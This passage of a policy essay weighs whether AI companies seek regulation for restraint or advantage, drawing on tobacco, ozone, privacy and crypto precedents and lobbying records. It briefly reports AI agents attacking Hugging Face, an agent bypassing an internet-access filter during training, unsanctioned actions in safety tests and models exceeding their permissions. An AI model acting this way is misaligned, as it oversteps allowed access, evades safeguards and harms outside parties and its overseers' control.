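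Public rankings may also not reflect what companies know about their own progress. Freedom Bunker cites a Reuters report in which Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. A company that holds back models could look level with its rivals but believe it is well ahead. Google may also have reason to think it is winning, since Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

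### What rank doesn't explain

A firm's business model can also affect which side it takes. Meta published its models' weights for years and earns nearly all its money from advertising. A rule that made open releases riskier would have hurt it even if Llama had been the best model in the world. Rank doesn't explain Nvidia's position, because Nvidia sells chips to every lab and has no place in the race to defend. But a limit on training could reduce its sales.

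Another reason laggards defend openness is that it would erase the leader's advantage and let them catch up without doing the same research. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan adds that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals.

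Business models don't explain Anthropic's position. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling access to its own models, and its prospectus describes a continuous release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Google could afford a delay more easily because it has advertising income. If business models determined which side firms took, Anthropic would have been among the loudest opponents of a limit on the speed of AI development.

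Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. When Musk backed SB 1047, he had been warning about AI for a decade and had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. These beliefs explain the two supporters of the bill whose positions we would not predict from their companies' rank. But this explanation risks being circular, because we mostly learn what executives believe from the same public statements we are trying to explain.

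Employees have some power because good researchers can choose where to work. The AI Futures Project reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. Pressure from staff hasn't produced the same policy everywhere. Current employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed the letter supporting SB 1047, but their companies opposed the bill.

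A rich company has more to lose in a liability lawsuit. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed or criticised SB 1047, while xAI, Anthropic and the small developer Imbue supported it. In August 2024 Microsoft was worth about $3 trillion, Google's parent Alphabet about $2 trillion and Meta about $1.3 trillion. Investors had valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, xAI at $24 billion, Anthropic at roughly $18 billion and Imbue at about $1 billion.

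One possible reason is that a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If Alphabet and Anthropic each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, Alphabet's expected bill would be $1 billion, but Anthropic's would be $18 million because it was worth only $18 billion. The law would therefore deter Alphabet much more, even if their models were equally dangerous.

That fits the 2024 positions far better than rank does. But Anthropic has since become one of the rich companies. Hot Air puts its public-offering value at about $1.5 trillion, more than 80 times its value during the fight over SB 1047. If fear of lawsuits drove its policy, Anthropic should now be asking for protection from them. Instead, Amodei wrote in November that obeying a federal AI law shouldn't shield a company from liability.

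OpenAI took one position in 2026 before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and another afterward. It stayed near the front throughout, so the accident explains the timing of the change much better than its rank does. Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities, which is compatible with that explanation.

Accidents explain less about the other companies' positions. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, Freedom Bunker reports. But Anthropic had already asked for power to block releases in June. Meta's models had also broken the company's safeguards, according to Common Dreams, yet Mark Zuckerberg said in September that labs should police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

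### How much can seven companies prove?

The three companies that supported SB 1047 were the three least valuable of the seven. There are 35 ways to pick three companies from seven, so if the companies had taken sides at random, the chance of getting these three supporters would have been one in 35, or about 3 percent.

That calculation would mean more if wealth had been the only explanation on offer. Rank, business model, beliefs and accidents are four others, and an analyst could have told a plausible story for a match in either direction. (Rich companies might support regulation because they can afford it.) If five independent explanations each have two chances in 35 of matching perfectly by luck, the probability that at least one does is

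1 − (33 ÷ 35)^5 ≈ 25%

Even a perfect match is therefore weak evidence, and rank doesn't match the firms' positions perfectly. Adding more years helps less than it seems to, because the twelve positions in the table come from only five companies, and four are OpenAI's.

A change in one company's rank is more informative, because its founders and business model stay roughly the same. The best example so far is Anthropic, which asked for stricter rules as it rose from fourth place to the front over two years. This fits the common claim, but the models also became more dangerous in that time, and Anthropic had said in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense within two or three years. The claim would look much stronger if Anthropic fell well behind and began to oppose the limits it now requests.

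## What happened when firms in other industries asked to be regulated?

AI companies have been asking for binding rules since 2023, but Congress hasn't passed the strong ones, so nobody can yet observe who would gain from them. Other industries have longer records. The largest American cigarette maker and the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals both asked for regulation and got it. A crypto exchange asked for a law and collapsed before Congress could vote on it. In Europe, a privacy law that no company had requested let economists measure what regulation did to competition. These are famous cases, so they can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

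### Philip Morris and the cigarette law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, spent years fighting an attempt by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes. It won in March 2000, when the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the agency that power. But the company had decided to support regulation a month earlier, according to Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), a critical study of the bill that preceded the final law.

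California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wants FDA Tobacco Regulation* reports that the company told Congress it would accept FDA oversight of manufacturing and ingredients, and a duty to disclose nicotine and certain cancer-causing substances. It also wanted protection from damages claims under state law. When a draft bill in 2000 omitted this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Barker adds that Philip Morris publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating terms.

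Litigation later forced Philip Morris to release internal documents that show what it hoped to gain from regulation. In 1996 it began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation, keep its political influence and recruit good staff. A 1998 legal paper proposed that the government take over the job of informing smokers about the risks. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) interprets this as a way to shift liability away from cigarette companies. According to UCSF (2005), where researchers studied the documents, the company's own market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Philip Morris could benefit from that belief even if the FDA did very little.

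Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill. They argued that tighter limits on advertising would protect the market leader, because smaller brands need advertising to win over Marlboro smokers. Several earlier studies had found that advertising restrictions made the cigarette market more concentrated. But Barker points out that less advertising would probably shrink the whole market, and that a 1998 legal settlement had already restricted most cigarette advertising.

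Congress passed the law in June 2009. New products generally needed the FDA's approval, but products on sale by 15 February 2007 did not, which favoured established brands. The law banned strawberry and chocolate flavours but exempted menthol. The exemption helped Lorillard, which had fought the bill, because its main brand, Newport, was a menthol cigarette. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes both before the law and ten years after it, so the law may have protected its lead but didn't visibly enlarge it.

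The effect on smoking is harder to isolate. About 21 percent of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 12 percent did in the early 2020s, but the rate had been falling for decades, and taxes, smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes also contributed. The law let the FDA require cigarette makers to reduce nicotine, but not to zero, and it barred the agency from banning cigarettes. The FDA also had to consider whether each standard was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues predicted that these conditions would lead to years of lawsuits. Lawsuits did keep the law's graphic warnings off cigarette packs for more than a decade, although the companies relied mainly on free-speech arguments rather than these conditions.

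Glantz and colleagues also describe an earlier compromise that backfired. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to balance the advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which had influenced people more than the advertisements had.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's dominant producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company resisted regulation for more than a decade. In 1986 it began supporting an international limit on production. It wanted the transition away from CFCs to take 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required countries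 to halve production by 2000.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why a limit on CFCs could help DuPont, which made them. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. DuPont had identified substitutes, but they would cost five to ten times as much, and customers wouldn't switch while CFCs were available. A limit would create a market for the substitutes. If DuPont sold only 40 percent of the old volume at five times the price, its revenue would double. Consumers would hardly notice, since a refrigerator that contained $2 worth of CFCs would cost at most $18 more.

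A treaty would also bind foreign rivals. In the 1970s the United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans and most European governments had not, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. By 1986 a lawsuit settlement required the EPA to decide whether to restrict CFCs again. In *Clean Air Warrior*, NRDC, the environmental group that brought the suit, says the Reagan administration knew that American companies would be at a disadvantage if only they faced a ban. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that it wouldn't favour European producers. AI companies make the same collective-action argument today, but DuPont had already lost business because of restrictions that most of its European rivals didn't face.

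DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. The company had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger, and its chairman later said it acted as soon as it had hard evidence. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, notes that within weeks of the promise a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". Another popular explanation is that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were expiring, but Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont’s CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, says they expired in the 1940s.

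DuPont's change of policy in 1986 doesn't show whether science or profit motivated it, because both supported the change. British scientists had just discovered the ozone hole, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would do serious damage. The two motives conflicted more clearly over HCFCs, substitutes that still harmed the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and it opposed strict limits on them on the grounds that nothing else would be ready in time. That may have been true, but the commercial explanation predicts this behaviour better. Decades later, a company that had split off from DuPont asked the EPA to help it hold off greener competitors to its newest coolants, according to The Intercept (2018).

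The treaty helped the few large chemical companies that could make the substitutes. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost out, and governments rejected a rule that would have forced the large companies to license their technology. But DuPont gained less than it had planned. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and voted to phase out the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether.

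The treaty DuPont supported worked and benefited the public, even though the company probably acted largely out of self-interest. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production completely, and scientists came to expect the ozone hole to close around the middle of this century. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes a later setback, when air measurements showed that someone was illegally making one of the banned chemicals, and many clues pointed to China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

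### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The regulation limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Ten months later, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg asked other countries to adopt similar rules, which Facebook by then had some reason to favor.

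In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. They used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and record which vendors the browser contacted. They scanned the sites just before enforcement began and 13 more times by early December.

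Within a week, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration rose by 17 percent, with most of the increase coming from Google and Facebook's gains in relative share. A large vendor can lose customers and still gain share. For example, if it drops from 50 contracts to 47 while its smaller competitors together drop from 50 to 38, its share rises from 50 to 55 percent.

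| | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendors per site, all types** | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| **Concentration, all types** | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| **Advertising vendors per site** | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| **Concentration in advertising** | Up 25% | Up 6% |

The decline in vendors served the law's purpose, since fewer companies received data about each visitor. The decline may have faded partly because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, and even a fine of 4 percent of revenue deters little if companies don't expect to pay it.

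The one-week figures are the most reliable. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, because the law could affect any website that served Europeans. They also had only one scan from before enforcement, and sites had been adding vendors for years, so the later figures may understate the law's effect. They didn't observe prices, so they couldn't tell whether Google and Facebook used their larger share to charge more.

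The study is useful for AI mainly because it shows how the big vendors gained. Websites chose them, perhaps because they offered better products or seemed legally safer. Business customers might do the same under an AI safety law, even one that exempted small developers. But the GDPR had no revenue threshold like California's $500 million, and dropping an advertising vendor takes far less effort than replacing an AI model that a business depends on. The study also can't show how a limit on training would affect competition, because the GDPR didn't restrict how quickly anyone could develop a better product.

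### FTX and the crypto bill

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, campaigned for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. The Senate bill would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission more money and more power over crypto trading. The head of an industry association called him and FTX "the driving force" behind it, according to *SBF is about to be grilled by Congress* (Schwartz, 2022). *The 'SBF Bill'* (CoinDesk, 2022) reports that he had given $5.2 million to Joe Biden's presidential campaign and spent another $40 million, mainly on Democratic candidates, before the 2022 midterm elections.

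Under the bill, FTX stood to gain a regulator it knew well, the CFTC. Bankman-Fried had met the agency's chairman, Rostin Behnam, ten times about a separate application. The main alternative was the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose chairman considered nearly every cryptocurrency a security and called the bill "too light-touch". Bankman-Fried's support for the bill caused friction with other industry leaders, according to The Block's *Senators moving forward with SBF-backed bill after FTX collapse*.

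FTX went bankrupt in November. Bankman-Fried had directed customers' money to his own trading firm, which lost billions of dollars. The bill's sponsors said the collapse made it more urgent, but it never became law. Behnam told senators that the bill could in theory have restrained FTX, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*. That seems optimistic, because the exchange that failed was based in the Bahamas and officially turned away American customers.

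The collapse made the bill's most prominent supporter a liability, though the bill's text had not changed. People Schwartz interviewed thought the scandal had stalled this bill but increased the appetite for broader regulation. Any AI bill that Congress associates with one company runs a similar risk.

### How AI differs

When Congress regulated cigarettes, health officials could count more than 400,000 American deaths from smoking each year, but no such count is possible for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. The ozone treaty is a closer precedent, because governments signed it while scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Within months, scientists found strong evidence against CFCs, and in less than three years governments went from agreeing to halve production to agreeing to end it. An AI law could also start with modest limits and tighten them as evidence accumulated.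 But the treaty limited tonnes of specific chemicals, and chemists could estimate how much ozone each would destroy, while the amount of computation an AI system uses, measured in FLOP, is not a dependable guide to how dangerous it is.

DuPont also had something more expensive to sell once CFCs were gone. An AI company that had to wait 90 days before using a new model in its research would have no such replacement to sell. It would have to benefit in another way, such as through a lower risk of disaster, weaker competitors or a better reputation. A company can improve its reputation through regulation that leaves its main product on the market, as Philip Morris did. If CAISI had to test every frontier model but couldn't block any, customers might still assume that a tested model was safe.

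Limits on AI would also be harder to enforce. Scientists detected the illegal CFC production by sampling the air, which didn't require the producer's permission. They have no comparable way to detect a secret training run, so an AI regulator would need access to data centres or to the companies themselves.

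## Do the requests aim at restraint or at advantage?

DuPont's motives were clearest over HCFCs, where science and profit conflicted. AI companies' motives are also easiest to judge when a company that wants every lab to slow down would act differently from one that wants to get ahead of its rivals.

How much an act should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is under one motive than under the other:

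new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the company wants restraint ÷ chance if it wants advantage)

AI companies have published many essays calling for regulation, but these are poor evidence of whether a company wants restraint or advantage, because either kind of company would be likely to publish one. Some made-up numbers illustrate this. If the two motives start out equally likely, and a company that wants restraint would publish such an essay 90 percent of the time and one that wants advantage 80 percent of the time, an essay moves the odds only to 9 to 8 in favor of restraint. Turning down a liability shield would be stronger evidence. If the two would do that 60 percent and 20 percent of the time, it would move the odds from even to 3 to 1.

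### Six tests

| Test | If the company wants restraint | If it wants advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Would the rule bind its own next model? | Yes, including models it uses only internally | The rule starts later or mainly burdens others |
| Does it back bills that cost it something? | Yes | Only bills it already complies with |
| Does its lobbying match its public words? | Yes | Its lobbyists ask for weaker rules |
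| Does it accept terms it dislikes? | Yes, if the bill still restrains everyone | It withdraws its support |
| Does it already follow the rule? | As far as it can afford to alone | Only the cheap parts |
| Does it want pre-emption or a liability shield in return? | No, or only for an equally strict federal law | Yes |

Whether a company already follows its own proposed rule is the weakest test of its motives, because almost any answer is consistent with seeking either restraint or advantage. A company that doesn't follow the rule may be insincere, or it may be right that no company can go first without losing ground to its rivals. One that does may be sincere, or it may want its rivals to pay costs it has already paid. Private lobbying and what a company asks for in return for its support are better evidence, because requests it doesn't expect the public to see do little for its reputation.

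### What the record shows for each company

"Not known" means the public record doesn't settle the matter. "No request" means the company hasn't asked for a binding limit on frontier models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binds its next model** | Tests, but no veto | Yes | Not known | No request | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, under SB 1047 |
| **Backs costly bills** | Sometimes | Sometimes | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 | Criticised SB 1047 | SB 1047 |
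| **Lobbying matches words** | Often not | Not always | Not known | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| **Accepts terms it dislikes** | Audits in Illinois | Some, in SB 1047 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| **Already follows the rule** | Partly | Partly | Not known | No request | Not known | Not known |
| **Wants pre-emption or a shield** | Pre-emption, in 2025 | Pre-emption in October 2026, not in November | Antitrust exemption | Not known | Not known | Not known |

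Fourteen of the 36 entries are unknown, all for the four companies that have asked for less. This makes OpenAI and Anthropic look worse by comparison, because a company that never asks for regulation can hardly contradict itself. Meta does well on the third test only because its spending against strict state rules matches its public opposition to them.

OpenAI has the worst record on that test. It tried to narrow the EU's rules in 2022 and 2023 while publicly calling for regulation, and it now says it "has supported" SB 53, which it didn't endorse before Newsom signed it. A smaller question is whether its latest lobbying matches its public statements. In September Altman and Lehane both said that OpenAI could cooperate with rivals without an antitrust exemption, but the company lobbied that quarter on antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and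 Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The two could be consistent, since a company can want a protection it doesn't need. The topics listed on a lobbying form also don't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it backed compulsory audits in Illinois, although one of its sharpest critics had expected it to ask for a bill without them.

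Anthropic's October draft is the best evidence that the company is seeking advantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, argues that a document written for congressional staff is a better guide to what a company wants than an essay written for the public. That's usually right, but lobbyists also write drafts that they think the current Congress might pass, so a weak draft can reflect low expectations. Tech Trenches reports that within days of the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the draft's language on pre-emption. The midterm elections were still about two weeks away, so their result can't be the only reason Amodei later asked for a federal floor. But the clause had already become embarrassing, and a company seeking advantage might have changed it too.

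Anthropic has also loosened its own rules before they applied. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which require progressively stronger safeguards, by the time any of its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the full definition. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had promised. Amodei now wants an agency to set capability levels and their safeguards in advance, which Anthropic didn't fully do for its own models.

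There is little evidence on the others. Musk backed a bill that would probably have covered xAI's next models and didn't ask for changes, but the evidence for this is one post on X from 2024. Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023 and criticised a milder bill the following year. Hassabis proposed a testing gate for frontier models in July 2026, according to Tech Trenches, but it's unclear whether Google would support a law that created one.

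### Lobbying and election spending

| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Election and advocacy money |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | $1.53 million | No company gift known; its president and his wife gave $50 million |
| **Anthropic** | $2.11 million | $40 million to Public First Action, not for candidate elections; Amodei gave $1 million |
| **Google** | Usually over $3 million | Backed committees in California; its share isn't known |
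| **Meta** | Not known | $65 million, of which it got $25 million back |
| **Microsoft** | At least $2 million | Not known |
| **xAI** | Not known | No company gift known; Musk gave about $474 million |

The lobbying figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and those for Google and Microsoft are their usual quarterly spending as reported by UA.News. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest, rising about 42-fold since the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby. It spent at least $50,000 that quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the industry has lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

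Election money is easier to interpret, because the two main networks want different laws. Leading the Future is a group of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts the group's total funding at $125 million.

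Leading the Future announced that the first candidate it would oppose was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the group's complaint that the act was part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would help China. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal pre-emption. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and the rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026) analysed federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed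 regulation.

After that, the networks mostly stayed out of close contests. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and Stan puts its general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. If donors gave $125 million and just over $20 million remained at the end, this direct campaigning, about $37 million in total, was only a little more than a third of its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising the rest of Sledge's analysis, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

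Brockman's donations are awkward for OpenAI because he helped fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's author, and OpenAI now lists that act among the laws it has supported. But the money was his own, and OpenAI doesn't control how its president spends it. He withdrew a planned further gift of $25 million in September, the month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He may have changed his mind, or he may have judged that the spending had failed. Altman said something similar to the second explanation a month later, when he called AI money in politics clearly not working.

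Anthropic has funded the side that wants stronger safeguards. It gave Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence the election of any candidate. Scripps News says that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic. That share looks too high, because Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the total three weeks before the second gift. A closer estimate is $40 million out of at least $100 million.

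The restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift for education can free a group's own money for elections. Suppose a group has $50 million of its own and plans to spend $30 million on education and $20 million on elections. A restricted gift of $40 million would cover all the education, and the group could spend its whole $50 million on elections. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that Public First Action supports two committees that give money to candidates. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that can spend on elections directly.

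These gifts suggest that Anthropic's private conduct matches its words. They count for less as sacrifices, because at $65 billion a year in revenue, Anthropic takes in $40 million about every five and a half hours. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) cites critics who say the company wants regulation to hinder competitors. A company with that aim would also have considered $40 million a small amount to spend on it.

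Freeman (2026) reports in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* that Meta gave $45 million to a committee for state races nationwide and $20 million to another for California. Brian Rice, its head of public policy, said inconsistent state rules threatened innovation and investment, according to Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025). By late August the committees had returned $25 million to Meta. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Politico found that committees backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature before the end of May.

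Musk's total is the largest, but it is the least informative because his gifts could reflect his views on almost anything. *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (El Cronista, 2026) counts his disclosed gifts since January 2025, nearly all of which went to general Republican causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Brockmans' $50 million also went mainly to Republican campaigns.

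Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, exaggerated when he told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the most expensive race. But neither network is asking for a limit on the speed of AI development. They disagree mostly about safeguards and pre-emption.

### OpenAI's pauses

A frontier developer gives up more by delaying its work than by publishing an essay. OpenAI has paused work several times since July 2026, each time after something had gone wrong.

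On 18 August, a month after it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in tests.

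These pauses were expensive, and they show that a lab can stop without a law or an agreement, but they are weak evidence of motive. A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped after its agents broke into another business, because a second attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Infobae reports. Even the decision to shelve the model could have been commercial, since business customers don't want software that ignores its permissions. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI's framework requires it to slow or stop when it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, so the company could also have been keeping a promise.

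A pause would be better evidence if it came before any accident, while competitors were gaining ground and the tests were merely unclear.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay comes closer to restraint. The company moved the start of early training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays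 costly.

Tech Trenches gives the most detailed sceptical reading of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft, and listed it among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, and 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as a first step towards the law he wanted.

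The delay is probably real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement to investors in the prospectus would carry legal risk. But Anthropic had decided on the delay for security reasons before the essay appeared, and stolen weights would hurt the company as well as the public, so a company that cared only about its own assets might also have waited six weeks. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of restraint, but outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks went to alignment and how much to security.

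The listing gave Anthropic reasons to talk about safety, but also reasons to hurry. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fell to around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reports. Executives under that pressure don't usually advertise a delay, though they might if they thought investors and business customers valued caution. The share price rose on the day of Amodei's essay, but that doesn't settle whether investors valued caution. A widely followed group of stock indexes was adding Anthropic at that day's close, and funds that track them had to buy the shares regardless.

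Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it looks. If a company has eight such events a year, evenly spaced, and a warning counts as close when it comes within 11 days of one, the eight windows cover 184 days, about half the year. Three warnings published at random would then all be close to an event about one time in eight.

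Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos models from February to June and, in Amodei's view, lost much of its lead. It still supplied Mythos Preview to selected businesses and government users, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, so it kept some of the benefit. Even so, a delay that long is hard to explain as publicity.

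### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic itself waits 14 days, but it wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than five days, while a 90-day wait delays it by 30.

That gap isn't in itself hypocrisy, since a lab facing a collective-action problem can be expected to do less voluntarily than it asks of everyone. Amodei made this point in June, when he told ABC News that a pause would work only if every relevant developer joined and others could verify it (*Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). But a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible would also choose a short wait.

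Whether anyone checks the 14-day wait would be better evidence of restraint or advantage than the wait's length. Anthropic exempts alignment and security work, and it decides which projects qualify. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei's essay mentions no outside check on the wait and no published log of which projects used the new model. Anthropic could easily add such a check, because it already has evaluators working inside the company. Refusing one would count against Anthropic much more than the shortness of the wait does. It would also matter whether the company lengthened the wait after trying it.

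### Other reasons to ask for a law

A developer might want regulation for reasons that have little to do with slowing the field or beating rivals.

Developers may be asking for limits to avoid a stricter law. In the November elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Miller and colleagues report that Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, called the results an early tremor of a bigger political earthquake. A 90-day wait looks mild beside a ban. But Amodei asked for the government to have power to block releases in June, when the president opposed new limits and a ban was a remote prospect. The threat of a stricter law therefore explains the timing of the November proposal better than it explains the June request.

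Lehane argues that technical leadership will count for little if people don't trust AI enough to use it. He told Politico that strong state rules could help halt or reverse public opposition. A company seeking public trust would support rules that people notice and find reassuring, whether or not they slow anything down. OpenAI's support for tests without a veto fits this motive quite well.

Many researchers care about safety and can easily find another job, so an executive with no strong views might still ask for regulation to keep them. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter to the same super PAC as Amodei. But employees who care this much would also notice if the company's lobbyists were asking for something else.

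A company might ask for binding rules to limit its liability. If it follows a detailed federal standard, it can cite that in court as evidence of reasonable care, even if the law grants no immunity. Amodei says that compliance shouldn't protect a careless company, which is evidence against this motive in Anthropic's case, though Anthropic could still benefit a little from having a standard to cite.

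Anthropic's October draft, which followed the forced withdrawal of two of its models, seems intended more to guard against arbitrary government orders than to slow AI development or burden competitors. The company was also in a legal dispute with the administration over the military's decision to label it a security risk.

A chief executive can at the same time fear a catastrophe, want to keep good researchers and hope that a rule will inconvenience xAI.

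### When motive matters

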